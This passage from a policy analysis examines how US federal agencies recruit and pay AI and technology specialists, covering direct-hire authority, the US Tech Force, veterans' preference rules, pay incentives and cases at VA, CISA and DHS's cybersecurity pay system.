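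The surge attracted far more applicants than the government had places for. The Presidential Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps together received over 2,500 applications for AI-related roles within two weeks of Biden's order, but planned to take only 86 AI-related fellows in 2024. So it made sense for OPM to cite a critical need instead of a shortage of candidates. The number of applicants doesn't show how many could have evaluated an advanced model, but it suggests that a lack of money for posts and of capacity to assess candidates limited hiring in these programs more than a lack of public interest did.

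Hiring also seems to have slowed. The government added about 34 people a month through March 2024, then about 11 a month until November. If the three programs met their plans for April to August, they would account for almost all of the later increase, and individual agencies would have hired hardly anyone. The apparent slowdown may also have arisen because OPM's count of "AI practitioners" excluded some of the supporting roles in the earlier count.

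The hiring target is also unclear. In April 2024 the Task Force said agencies planned to hire over 500 additional people through fiscal year 2025 and needed more than 350 beyond that. By July, according to Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*, the White House was describing its 200 hires to date as nearly half of a goal of 500, apparently counting hires made before the target was set. The 2025 hiring freeze then stopped most federal recruitment well before the deadline.

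### Evidence on speed and quality

Neither the Task Force nor the Merit Systems Protection Board measured how many days direct hire saves. Fourteen of the 19 human resources chiefs in the Board's survey said it made hiring more timely, but six also said the length of the process was still at least a slight hindrance. If direct hire eliminated the 16-day evaluation stage in OPM's 80-day plan and left the other stages unchanged, hiring would take 20 percent less time. The saving could be larger at an agency where ranking usually takes much longer than planned.

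Delays in security clearance can easily cancel out the time saved by direct hire. Eight of the 19 chiefs named clearance delays as a hindrance, which tied for the most common problem they reported. The legal think tank LawAI estimates in *US Tech Force* that a typical new hire waits two to six months or more for a clearance. An interim clearance would probably save such a recruit more time than direct hire.

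The evidence on quality is also mostly opinion. Fifteen of the chiefs said direct hire improved the quality of new employees, but they were judging a process their own offices ran. The Board also compared how many people left within three years. Direct hires seemed more likely to leave, but the difference disappeared among people in the same occupations. That is mildly reassuring, because hiring without ranking applicants could have produced more bad matches. But retention is a poor measure of quality in AI, where the best engineers may leave early because they get the best outside offers.

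Almost two-thirds of the appointments the Board studied were in medical occupations, which also complicates the evidence on veterans. Veterans made up 22 percent of direct hires and 50 percent of other competitive hires. The Board concluded that direct hire reduced veteran hiring in administrative jobs, which include IT, but its breakdown shows how veteran hires were distributed across job types, not the percentage of hires in each type who were veterans. A rough calculation from its figures puts veterans at about 22 percent of direct hires and 44 percent of other hires in professional and administrative jobs combined. The gap for IT alone could be much smaller, since nurses and doctors dominate the direct-hire group.

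OPM should be able to collect better evidence, because agencies must record a code, BAJ, on the personnel form of everyone they appoint under the AI authority. OPM could use the code to count these recruits and compare their hiring times and departures with those of other technical staff.

### The risk of a "talent blip"

Daniel Ho, a professor at Stanford Law School, welcomed the direct-hire authority in 2024 but warned that the hiring surge could become a "talent blip" without a workforce forecast and an occupational series for AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 had required OPM to estimate how many AI positions the government had, forecast how many it would need, and create or update an occupational series for them. Ho said OPM was more than a year and a half late in meeting these requirements.

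OPM found AI work in many occupations and reasonably concluded that new AI series would not suit agencies' different needs. A medical researcher who uses machine learning, for example, still needs to be qualified in medical research. But without a common label, the government has to ask each agency to count its own AI staff, which is partly why the surge figures are so uncertain.

OPM gave agencies guidance on AI jobs within existing occupations. In April 2024 it issued a model of the skills AI work requires, which it still includes in its *Merit Hiring Plan Resources*. That year it also published guidance on classifying AI positions and assessing candidates for them. The guidance helps agencies write job descriptions but does not include an estimate of how many specialists the government will need.

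In August 2026, OPM issued guidance on annual staffing plans and detailed hiring forecasts, according to FEDmanager's *OPM Pushes Agencies to Prioritize Tech Hiring in New Workforce Planning Guidance*. *OPM Directs Agencies to Prioritize AI and Tech Hiring* (Bordoloi, 2026) reported that agencies had to include hiring strategies for AI and other technical roles in plans due by September 30. OPM also set a governmentwide goal for early-career workers to make up at least 33 percent of external hires, according to *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026). The plans could supply much of the forecast that Ho wanted if OPM combines them and agencies count AI jobs the same way.

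Ho was right that the surge was fragile. A forecast would not have protected it from a change of president and a hiring freeze, but it might have given agencies a stronger case for permanent funding beforehand.

### Faster selection at the same salary

Direct hire does not change what an agency can pay. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force acknowledged that the government could not match private-sector pay for technical roles and asked Congress to consider new pay authorities as well as faster hiring.

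Direct-hire authority is most useful for candidates whose other offers pay about as much as the government. It is much less likely to persuade a senior engineer who could earn $350,000 at an AI company. Starting 16 days sooner at the federal cap of $197,200 would bring that engineer a one-time gain of about $8,600, while the company would pay $152,800 more each year.

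## Schedule A appointments and the US Tech Force

A Schedule A appointment places a job outside the competitive service, whereas direct hire fills a job within it. An agency using Schedule A can recruit without a public notice, but it usually has to apply some form of veterans' preference, which direct hire does not require. That difference became important for the US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to place about 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for two years each.

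### The legal exception

Schedule A covers jobs that are neither confidential nor policy-making and for which ordinary examining is impracticable, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Excepted Service* (2023). It lists separate hiring authorities, each with its own letter, for positions such as chaplains and lawyers. Another authority covers university professors with special qualifications, who can work for an agency for up to 130 days a year. That would suit a machine-learning professor who wants to keep running a university laboratory.

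In December 2023 OPM used paragraph (i)(3), which covers temporary and part-time jobs, for people who would support the government's AI work in non-technical roles. These could plausibly include an analyst who only drafts AI regulations, and so falls outside the direct-hire authority, or a contract specialist who buys computing time. A temporary Schedule A appointment normally lasts up to a year, and the agency can extend it by one more year, although OPM can set other limits. The 2023 appointments were for staff who would help carry out President Biden's AI order, which is no longer in force, so it is unclear whom an agency could still appoint.

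The Tech Force uses paragraph (r), which covers fellowships and similar programs, including exchanges that bring experienced people from industry into an agency. These appointments can last up to four years. The paragraph describes programs that draw on "limited applicant pools", which fits the Tech Force awkwardly because it advertises nationwide.

### Veterans' preference without scores

OPM reminded agencies in the Federal Register (2024) that every excepted hiring authority is subject to the same rules on veterans' preference unless OPM grants an exemption. Under those rules, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Employment in the Excepted Service* (2025), an agency can either score applicants out of 100 and add the usual points for veterans' preference, or decide who is qualified without scoring them.

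An unscored list makes veterans' preference stronger than a scored one does. For an IT job, veterans with a disability rating of at least 10 percent come first, followed by other people with 10-point preference, then those with 5-point preference, and finally those without preference. The agency must choose from the highest group as long as at least three candidates remain in it.

Suppose the top group contains ten veterans and the best cloud engineer is in the bottom group. Eight of the ten must accept jobs, withdraw or otherwise leave the list before the manager can consider the next group. Even then, choosing someone from that group over one of the two remaining veterans requires a formal pass-over. A manager with one vacancy will probably never reach the engineer.

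On a scored list, five extra points would not put a weak programmer above an excellent one, although disabled veterans would still go to the top for IT jobs. Scores matter more for computer scientist jobs at GS-9 and above, where, as in competitive hiring, disabled veterans do not automatically go to the top. OPM noted in the Federal Register that the law behind the "rule of many" also affected selection in the excepted service, so these details may have changed since January 2025.

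### One candidate's route into government

The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* describes two ways for a software engineer who hears about the Tech Force in June 2026 to apply. On the public track, she registers at TechForce.gov and receives links to USAJOBS announcements. On the industry track, a participating technology company nominates her, and she receives a link to a separate announcement that does not appear in public searches. Direct hire requires public notice, so it would not allow the industry-track announcement.

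One USAJOBS announcement from that month was for "forward deployed engineers" at the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and other agencies. Applicants submit a résumé of no more than two pages and a questionnaire about their qualifications. They then take up to two hours of online tests of general skills, such as reasoning and teamwork, and a 90-minute coding test that a contractor runs for OPM. Only applicants who pass both stages of testing advance to a résumé review and an interview.

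OPM puts all passing applicants on a shared certificate, a list from which many agencies can hire for up to a year. Veterans come first, but the list is otherwise unranked, so someone who barely passed the coding test has the same standing as someone who solved every problem.

Agencies then hold their own interviews, check references and make offers. An engineer who accepts a tentative offer may no longer be considered by other agencies, but she may also lose her place if she declines it. Someone who wants to test AI models could have to decide on an offer from the IRS before the AI testing center at NIST has seen her name. LawAI suggested that OPM consider a system in which candidates and agencies both state their preferences, like the one that matches new American doctors with hospitals.

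After receiving a tentative offer, the engineer undergoes a background investigation and, for some posts, must obtain a security clearance. The hiring agency appoints her and pays her from its own budget. Her appointment lasts two years, or up to four if the agency extends it, and she has no right to another federal job afterwards.

LawAI pointed out that Schedule A hiring can in theory be very fast, because agencies don't have to rate and rank applicants. The Tech Force has used some of the time saved to test applicants. In the June announcement, OPM expected agency interviews to begin in August, about two months after applications opened and before any background investigation. The tests are probably worth the delay, since they measure skill better than self-ratings do. But using pass marks discards much of the information the tests provide about the strongest candidates.

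### Higher grades instead of higher pay scales

Schedule A gives agencies no extra power over salaries. The Tech Force's advertised pay of $150,000 to $200,000 comes from ordinary General Schedule rates at high grades. Most positions are at GS-13 and GS-14 (Smith, 2025, *You can make up to $200K working in Trump’s new ‘Tech Force’*).

In Washington, where most of the posts are, GS-14 pay in 2026 runs from about $144,000 at step 1 to about $187,000 at step 10. A GS-14 recruit there has to start at step 3 to earn $150,000. The Commerce Department lets its offices offer a higher starting step under the usual rule for superior qualifications or a special need. A GS-13 in Washington earns $150,000 only near the top of the grade. General Schedule salaries are capped at $197,200, so none can reach $200,000, and a GS-14 reaches the cap only in the San Francisco area. Agencies with their own pay bands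 can hire from the same lists at an equivalent level.

GS-14 is a senior grade for a program that OPM promotes to people early in their careers, five grades above the usual starting point for someone with a master's degree. The Tech Force requires no degree, and applicants can show the necessary skills through tests and paid or unpaid experience. For a strong young programmer, being able to start at GS-14 without a degree matters more than any change in hiring speed. The $315,000 salary that Anthropic advertised for a junior research post is 308 percent more than the starting salary for a GS-9 in San Francisco, and still 110 percent more than a $150,000 Tech Force salary.

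This approach has drawbacks. A grade is supposed to reflect the difficulty of the work, so an agency that hires a 24-year-old at GS-14 must have GS-14 work for them to do. An IT specialist who has spent ten years reaching GS-12 may also resent a new colleague who starts two grades higher.

### Half the target after eleven months

OPM Director Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted the first group at work by the end of March 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA official says veterans' preference in federal hiring is hampering tech recruiting* (2026) reported that officials had said they could bring in all 1,000 people by then, while LawAI described a pilot group in the spring and the full 1,000 by September. The program missed both the March and September dates.

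The figures below for people hired and at work come from Alder (2026), *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*. The application figures come from Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates*. The figures for the June lists come from *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, a memo to agencies (Kupor, 2026).

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| December 15, 2025 | Launch, with a target of about 1,000 people |
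| March 2026 | Just under 10,000 applications, after 35,000 people had expressed interest; first two shared lists released |
| May 2026 | About 200 people hired, 10 of them at work |
| June 2026 | 911 qualified candidates available on three lists; about 60 people at work |
| November 17, 2026 | About 500 people at work |

The program sped up considerably over the summer, adding about 440 people in roughly five months, or 88 a month. At that pace, it would reach 1,000 around May 2027. Even at half its target, it had brought in about twice as many people as the Biden administration's AI talent surge reported in its first year.

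These figures overstate the net gain in technical staff. The administration had already closed 18F, a government digital consulting group, and cut much of the U.S. Digital Service. IT management also had among the most departures of any federal occupation in 2025, according to Federal News Network. Max Stier, head of the Partnership for Public Service, a civil service nonprofit, said the Tech Force overlapped significantly with earlier Digital Service work.

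The number of AI posts is unknown. The three Tech Force lists in Kupor's June memo were for data analysts, software engineers and project managers, all in the general IT series and none specifically for AI. The Commerce Department names AI as one of several areas its recruits may work in, along with cybersecurity and product management. The 500 people at work in November are therefore an upper limit on the number of AI specialists, which is probably much lower. LawAI judged that the program focused more on modernizing old computer systems than on evaluating advanced AI models, which was not on the program's list of projects.

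Later efforts may be easier to count. *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reported plans to recruit hundreds of engineers skilled in AI, machine learning, automation and data systems for the Department of War. In November Kupor said OPM would add more tracks for individual departments.

### Waiting to start work

In May, about 190 of the 200 people hired had not started work. Most of the delay then therefore came after selection, when neither Schedule A nor direct hire helps much. Kupor said that month that he was learning that government hiring takes time. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that onboarding was lengthy even when the Tech Force supplied candidates.

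Agencies may also have had too few people to process recruits. Jenny Mattingley, a vice president at the Partnership for Public Service who previously worked on federal hiring reform, told Government Executive that cuts to human resources staff were probably slowing recruitment. The administration was asking a smaller workforce to run an unfamiliar program quickly.

Interim security clearances would help with some of this. LawAI found that agencies use them unevenly, perhaps because officials overestimate the risk that a recruit will later fail the full investigation. Engineers who work on unclassified software could also start with only the checks their job requires. Agencies could make both changes without a new hiring authority.

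### Why shared lists go unused

OPM planned the Tech Force as "pooled hiring", in which it recruits and tests candidates once for many agencies. Kupor hoped the program would become a model for more centralized hiring, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). The administration wants shared lists to supply 60 percent of all federal hires within a few years. A list of people who have passed a coding test could be very useful to a small agency with no one who can judge a machine-learning engineer.

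Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026) reported that in January Kupor expected a shortage of candidates rather than a lack of interest from agencies. By June he was pressing agencies to use the candidate lists. In a memo, he told them to check the lists before advertising similar jobs, to put a senior official in charge, and to set internal targets for interviews and offers. He also named several possible obstacles, including unconfirmed funding, unclear job classifications and a lack of interviewers.

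Kupor had been partly right about supply. If the June lists excluded the 200 or so people already hired, about 1,100 people had qualified in total, barely more than the target. Agencies would have had to hire nearly all of them to meet it, and some were bound to take other jobs. But in June, 911 candidates were waiting for offers and only about 60 recruits were at work, so getting agencies to hire was the more urgent problem.

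Earlier pooled programs had run into similar trouble. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* found that agencies often screened candidates again, which cancelled out the time saved, or lost interest before making offers. In a 2024 memo, the White House and OPM had told agencies to check shared lists before starting a new search, but agencies mostly had not done so. OPM's Presidential Management Fellows program, for people early in their careers, ran until 2025, and about half of the finalists in its last decade never got a federal post. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which probably discouraged them.

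The Federation recommends letting people with relevant expertise help design the tests, so that agencies trust the results. This seems right for AI work. A general coding test can show that someone writes sound software, but an office that evaluates AI models also needs people who can design experiments. If the test does not measure that skill, the office has good reason to interview everyone again.

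### The Waterman case

In July 2026 Pete Waterman, a career official at the General Services Administration (GSA), complained on LinkedIn that veterans' preference was keeping experienced engineers out. He directed FedRAMP, the program that sets security standards for cloud services used by the government. He called the preference "brutally unfair" when it prevented any consideration of non-veterans. He wrote that the Tech Force would not let his team look at other candidates until it had made offers to all the veterans.

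Waterman also said his human resources office had reviewed only veteran applicants, although FedRAMP had expected to see the people with the most relevant experience, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP director put on admin leave after veterans’ hiring preference comments*. GSA put him on leave, and its administrator, Edward Forst, said the agency had "zero tolerance" for remarks disparaging veterans, who made up about 30 percent of its workforce. MeriTalk reported that Waterman returned to work on August 27.

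His account of the Tech Force is close to what the rules require for an unscored list. Some people replied that many veterans were qualified for the work, and that training human resources staff better would help more than blaming the law. Both points can be true. A veteran who passes the coding test may be a good software engineer but know little about cloud security, while a non-veteran with ten years in the field waits further down the list.

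Mattingley described a program she had helped lead that tested applicants' skills before applying veterans' preference, so that everyone with preference was technically qualified. The Tech Force already does this, but a pass mark for general software skills cannot identify the best person for a specialized job. A separate list with a cloud security test, or a scored test for computer scientist jobs, would reduce this problem without weakening veterans' rights. An agency could also use direct hire, which avoids veterans' preference altogether, for IT or AI posts that qualify.

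It is unclear how many specialists the rule has kept out, because Kupor's memo gives the number of qualified candidates on each list but not how many have veterans' preference. If only a few of the candidates on a list of 431 software engineers are veterans, agencies will soon be able to consider everyone else, but a small office may never reach the other candidates if there are a hundred veterans.

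In response to questions about delays in November, an OPM spokesperson told Alder that the Tech Force was hiring on a rolling basis, that agencies were "hungry for this talent" and that the program would meet its goal. Kupor said it was "going really well". Faster hiring since June supports some of that optimism, but OPM's reply did not address Waterman's complaint about how agencies have to choose from the lists.

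### Companies on both sides of the job

About 30 companies joined the Tech Force at its launch, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. OPM later added others, including Cisco and Scale AI. The companies provide training and mentors, can nominate their own employees, and help recruits move into private-sector jobs afterwards. Kupor told Fortune (2026) that he wanted more people who had spent their careers in industry to work in government for a couple of years.

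This is a reasonable offer from an agency that cannot match industry pay. A manager can gain government experience without giving up a career in industry, and a younger recruit can meet future employers. But the prospect of a later job at a company also gives recruits a reason to favor it. An engineer who hopes to return to a cloud provider may hesitate to recommend that an agency cancel that provider's contract, even if nobody has promised the engineer a job.

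The main safeguard is that company nominees become federal employees and must take unpaid leave or resign from their companies. Federal ethics law then bars them from working on matters that directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. The Commerce Department reviews the duties of industry nominees for conflicts it could not manage. Federal law also restricts some dealings with the government after an employee leaves.

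Nominees do not have to sell their company shares. A Justice Department opinion also lets Tech Force managers keep unvested stock awards, according to Briefly's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*. Few senior people would join without this permission, because they could lose more in shares than they would earn from the government. But agencies must then keep them away from a wider range of decisions. An engineer on leave from OpenAI could hardly test OpenAI's models for the government, and evaluating a close competitor's models could raise the same problem. The arrangement is much safer for someone modernizing a benefits website.

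In August 2026 the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) asked OPM's inspector general to investigate a possible conflict of interest over Kupor's shares in Robinhood, a financial services company that he had publicly promoted as a Tech Force partner. CREW's *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest* (2026) cited disclosures showing that he had sold between $1.7 million and $3.5 million of the stock. An OPM spokesperson said his ethics review had not required him to sell because OPM had no financial relationship with Robinhood.

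CREW's request alleges that Kupor broke the law but does not establish that he did. OPM's answer is incomplete, because a company can benefit from publicity and access to recruits without receiving money from the agency. CREW said it was unclear what safeguards the Tech Force had for people moving back into industry. OPM could partly address that concern by publishing how many recruits came from each partner company, which agencies they joined and where they went afterwards.

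## Bonuses, special rates and other additions to General Schedule pay

Neither direct hire nor Schedule A raises an AI specialist's salary, but existing law gives agencies several ways to add to that pay. In *Pay Flexibility, Incentive Pay, and Leave and Workforce Flexibility Programs*, Ahuja (2024), then OPM's director, listed these additions for AI staff and told agencies they could combine several for one recruit.

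OPM wrote that guidance to carry out President Biden's AI order. Separate laws authorize the payments, so agencies could still use them after the order ended. Hinton (2025) reminded agencies of them that December in *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence*. OPM has since loosened the rules for three of the payments.

### Limits and approvals

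| Tool | Limit in 2026 | Who approves it | Effect on pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher starting step | Step 10 of the grade | Agency | Raises salary |
| Recruitment or relocation incentive | 25% of annual salary per year of agreed service, or 50% for a critical need; 100% in total | Agency | Bonus, in one payment or installments |
| Retention incentive | 25% of salary for an individual, 10% for a group; 50% for a critical need | Agency; OPM above the normal limits | Temporary extra payments |
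| Student loan repayment | $10,000 a year, $60,000 in total | Agency | Payment toward the loan |
| Special rate for an occupation | $197,200 | OPM | Raises salary |
| Critical position pay | $253,100, or more with the OPM director's written approval | OPM, after consulting the White House budget office | Raises salary while the approval lasts |

An agency can start a new hire at a higher step for superior qualifications or a special need. This is the most lasting addition an agency can grant on its own, because it also increases the pension and every later percentage raise. Someone returning to government may also qualify for a higher step based on an earlier federal salary.

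A recruitment incentive is a bonus for a new employee who takes a job that would otherwise be hard to fill and agrees to stay for a set period of up to four years. A relocation incentive is the same kind of bonus for a current employee who has to move. Until February 2026, an agency needed OPM's permission to pay more than 25 percent of salary per year of service. OPM's *Recruitment and Relocation Incentive Waivers* (2025) now lets agencies approve up to 50 percent themselves if the skills are critical to an important mission. The total still can't exceed one year's salary, so an agency can offer the maximum for two years of service instead of four.

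An agency can treat an AI job as hard to fill simply because OPM has approved direct hire for it. This saves paperwork, but a job that is hard to fill nationally may not be hard to fill at a particular office. The inspector general's office at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) noted that most of the department's official shortage occupations were still growing and were not critically understaffed at most facilities (VA OIG, 2025).

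Retention incentives are for employees who are likely to leave the federal government. The employee does not need an outside job offer. An agency can rely on what other employers pay for the same skills and on its own recent trouble in hiring.

A special rate raises pay for everyone in a chosen occupation and replaces locality pay where the special rate is higher. OPM can set the bottom of the special rate range up to 30 percent above the grade's ordinary maximum. But the usual pay cap still applies, according to OPM's *Maximum GS Pay Limitations*, so a special rate helps junior and mid-level staff more than the most senior specialists.

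### A GS-14 specialist in San Francisco

Suppose an agency hires an AI specialist at GS-14 in San Francisco at the start of the year. The salary at step 1 would be $157,236. The agency cites superior qualifications and offers step 10, where base and locality pay add up to $204,414. The pay cap reduces this to $197,200, which a special rate would not increase, and the specialist never receives the other $7,214.

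The agency then agrees to pay a recruitment incentive of 50 percent a year for two years, or $197,200 in total. It cannot pay a retention incentive until that agreement ends, so it waits until the third year to add one of 25 percent, or $49,300.

A separate limit applies to the total of salary, bonuses and similar payments. For General Schedule staff it equals level I of the Executive Schedule, which is $253,100 in OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026). According to OPM's *Aggregate Limitation on Pay*, the agency must hold any excess until the following calendar year, when it counts toward that year's limit. The next table assumes that salaries and limits stay at their 2026 levels.

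| Year | Salary | New incentive | Held over from last year | Paid this year | Held over to next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $197,200 | $98,600 | $0 | $253,100 | $42,700 |
| 2 | $197,200 | $98,600 | $42,700 | $253,100 | $85,400 |
| 3 | $197,200 | $49,300 | $85,400 | $253,100 | $78,800 |

The salary cap permanently reduces pay, whereas the annual limit only delays payment. If the specialist stays on with the same retention incentive, the agency can pay only $6,600 of the remaining $78,800 each year. If the specialist quits, the agency pays the whole sum after a 30-day break in service, which conflicts with the incentive's purpose of keeping the specialist.

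Student loan repayments do not count toward the annual limit, so the agency can add $10,000 a year if the specialist commits to stay for at least three years. This brings the full package to $868,100 over three years, or about $289,000 a year. A senior job at an AI company with a $350,000 salary would pay 21 percent more than this package, not counting shares, and 77 percent more than the capped federal salary alone. Once the recruitment incentive has run out, salary and a 25 percent retention incentive come to $246,500, and the AI company job would pay 42 percent more.

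### Salaries above the cap

Critical position pay is the only tool on the list that can raise a salary above the ordinary cap. The law reserves it for positions that need an extremely high level of expertise and are critical to an important mission. The agency may pay only as much as it needs to recruit or keep an exceptionally well-qualified person. No more than 800 positions across the government can have this pay at once.

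OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026), a rule issued in August, raised the normal maximum salary for critical positions from level II of the Executive Schedule (now $228,000) to level I. Previously, an agency needed "exceptional circumstances" to reach level I and the president's written approval to go higher. OPM's director can now approve a salary above level I if market data justify it. In May, President Trump had also authorized up to 400 such positions in national security investment programs, at salaries of up to $400,000.

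A $400,000 salary would exceed the $350,000 in the senior AI advertisement. Most AI evaluators would not work in an investment program, but an agency could ask OPM's director for a similar rate under the August rule. The president's 400 positions could fill half of the 800 allowed by statute, so agencies making these requests may eventually compete for the rest.

Agencies have barely used this authority. In 2025, OPM had approved it for 65 positions in 15 agencies, but only nine agencies used it, for 25 people in all. OPM blames the old criteria, which its regulations never defined and which agencies found hard to apply. The criteria may explain why agencies requested so few positions, but not why they left 40 approved positions unused. Vacancies or a lack of money seem more likely reasons for that.

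### Why agencies hold back

Agencies pay for most of these additions from their existing budgets. When OPM first proposed letting agencies approve larger bonuses, Federal News Network's *Agencies would have an easier time approving pay bonuses under OPM proposal* noted that using them would still depend on the money available. In the San Francisco example, the recruitment incentive alone costs as much as a year of the specialist's salary.

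Paperwork is a bigger obstacle for the tools that need OPM's approval. Sitterly (2019) told Congress that VA had to document market conditions for each special rate request, and that OPM then consulted other agencies that employed the same kind of staff. The Partnership for Public Service's *Comments on OPM Proposed Rule on Recruitment and Relocation Incentives* (2024) called OPM's case-by-case reviews "a major pain point". The group supported clearer oversight after the fact and asked whether OPM would regularly publish data on how agencies used the larger bonuses.

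Extra pay can also cause resentment, since a new GS-14 could receive $98,600 a year more than an equally senior colleague. Two people who commented on the 2025 incentive rule wanted agencies to be able to pay recruitment incentives to current federal employees, who can receive them only in limited cases. One agency asked OPM to restrict the larger bonuses to agencies with documented critical needs, so that "we aren't competing with everyone". OPM refused because it thought agencies could best judge their own needs. But if every agency offers the maximum, some of the money will only move specialists between agencies.

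Few agencies know whether their efforts to recruit and retain staff work. GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2025) examined five large departments that had taken steps to address inadequate funding and problems with recruitment and retention, and found that none had evaluated the results. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST and its AI testing center, expects to finish its evaluation in February 2030.

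### The special rate at Veterans Affairs

VA was the first agency to adopt a special rate for technology staff across its IT office. It applied to OPM in July 2022, won approval in January 2023 and began paying the higher salaries that July. Federal News Network reported that the rate expires in September 2027 and covers nearly all of the office's IT specialists, computer engineers and computer scientists. These are three of the four occupations in OPM's direct-hire authority for AI.

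CIO Dive reported that 99 percent of VA's IT staff received a raise, averaging 17 percent, or $18,000 a year. VA paid for the raises with money from the PACT Act, a 2022 law that expanded veterans' benefits. Other agencies could also adopt the rate but would first have to find the funds, according to Federal Times' *IT workers at VA get 17% pay boost to narrow gap* (2023).

Federal News Network's *VA's IT shop boosts retention through higher pay, more flexible schedules* reported that attrition in late 2023, after the raise, was nearly 10 percent lower than a year earlier, and that the office had made 1,000 new hires. The raise probably helped, but VA was also offering more flexible schedules, and large technology companies had been laying people off. There is no comparison group to show how much of the improvement came from pay.

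The evidence on hiring is weaker. VA had already reached about 97 percent of its target for IT specialists by July 28, 2023, twelve days after the raise took effect. By the end of March 2024, its technology office as a whole had 7,963 employees, or 97.7 percent of its goal, according to VA (2024). News of the January approval may have attracted some applicants early, but VA must have done most of the hiring at the old salaries.

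In 2024 a senior Republican on the House veterans committee demanded an "airtight case" for giving so many people the raise, according to Federal News Network's *House VA Committee leader demands 'airtight case' for VA IT employees*. The challenge was fair, because raising everyone's pay is an expensive way to keep a few people. An $18,000 raise for 7,000 people costs about $126 million a year, and most of them would have stayed anyway. If 10 percent of a staff of 7,500 had been leaving each year, cutting departures by a tenth would prevent 75 a year, at a cost of about $1.7 million each. This estimate ignores any benefit to recruitment, and the true attrition rate may have been higher.

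A narrower raise could have cost less, but it would have required managers to decide who deserved it. Federal News Network reported an estimated pay gap of 66 percent at VA before the raise. If that figure is a share of government pay, a 17 percent raise still left a gap of about 42 percent. VA kept the special rate in a tight 2025 budget, which suggests its leaders thought it was worth the money.

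### The cybersecurity retention payments

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), relied on retention incentives instead. Its predecessor began paying them in 2015 to keep cybersecurity experts who might leave for industry. Employees could receive 10 percent of salary as part of a group, or 20 to 25 percent individually if they held approved certifications. These rates were within the normal legal limits, so CISA did not need a waiver from OPM.

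In fiscal year 2023 someone complained to the DHS inspector general that CISA officials were knowingly approving payments to ineligible employees. The inspector general's September 2025 audit found that CISA had spent more than $138 million on the program in fiscal years 2020–24 and had targeted it poorly. Over 40 percent of CISA's staff were receiving payments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA at Risk After OIG Accuses it of Wasting Federal Funds*.

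The main findings, as MeriTalk reported them, were that CISA paid the incentive to 240 employees in support offices whose roles were not directly related to cybersecurity, and to another 132 in positions that, according to senior CISA staff, did not require unique qualifications. CISA also gave 348 people a total of $1.41 million in back pay that the rules did not allow. Two of the officials who helped oversee approvals received the incentive themselves.

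Smalley's *DHS inspector general* reports that the auditors could not trace the rest of the money because CISA's human resources office had kept no records of who received how much. They concluded that CISA had broadened eligibility without writing detailed procedures or putting anyone in central control. DHS had given CISA little regular guidance or oversight.

According to the audit, individual payments to people without critical skills were $21,000 to $25,000 a year. Even if all 372 ineligible employees had received $25,000 in each of the five years, the total would be $46.5 million, about a third of the $138 million spent. MeriTalk went further than these findings when it later wrote that all of it had gone to ineligible employees. The real figure could be higher or lower than $46.5 million, since records are missing and there may be other improper payments. The missing records also make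 it very hard to tell whether the incentive kept anyone from leaving.

CISA employees disagreed about who should have qualified for the program. One told Cybersecurity Dive that staff who write strategy or warn the public about ransomware also need to understand cybersecurity. Another said that people with no connection to cybersecurity had abused the program. Both can be right, but far more employees would qualify for knowing about cybersecurity than for being hard to replace and likely to leave. An AI office would face the same problem with policy analysts and program managers who understand AI but do not build or test models.

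CISA accepted all eight of the inspector general's recommendations. These included properly tracking the payments, limiting them to qualified people, moving the program to another office and considering whether to recover improper payments. CISA planned to make most of the changes by July 2026.

Within three months, however, CISA decided to end the program. It told staff that employees in non-cyber positions would lose the incentive on April 4, 2026, and everyone else by September 30. CISA said the payments had always been a temporary measure until DHS's separate pay system for cybersecurity staff was ready, and that it would use that system instead.

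The timing was risky because CISA had already lost a third of its workforce in 2025, and several employees said the incentive was a big part of why they had stayed. More than 70 percent of its Cybersecurity Division received it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Under the rules at the time of the announcement, recipients would have to compete for jobs in the new system, which DHS runs. One insider doubted that CISA could move so many people in under a year. An employee on the 25 percent rate who failed to win a place would take a 20 percent pay cut.

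## The Homeland Security pay system for cybersecurity staff

DHS launched the Cybersecurity Talent Management System (CTMS) in 2021, and CISA planned to use it in place of retention payments. CTMS is the fullest US attempt to replace civil service grades with pay based on skill. DHS tests each applicant, sets a salary using the results and market data, and gives no raises for length of service.

### Seven years from law to launch

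Congress authorized the system in 2014. The law lets the secretary of homeland security create whatever excepted-service positions the department's cybersecurity work requires (Chemical Facility Security News, *DHS Publishes Cybersecurity Talent Management System Rule*, 2021). The department did not publish its regulation, *Cybersecurity Talent Management System* (2021), until August 2021. The regulation took effect that November (FCW, *DHS stands up new excepted service for cyber talent*, 2021).

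The regulation replaces most of the rules that govern other federal jobs. eCFR's *Cybersecurity Talent Management System (CTMS)* (2021), the current text, sets aside General Schedule grades and pay, overtime, the usual recruitment and retention incentives, and the ordinary veterans' preference procedure. DHS must still actively recruit veterans, and it treats preference as "a positive factor" when choosing between finalists. A manager can therefore pick the strongest engineer even if several veterans passed the same tests. The Tech Force's unscored lists can prevent a manager from doing this.

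### Jobs defined by skill

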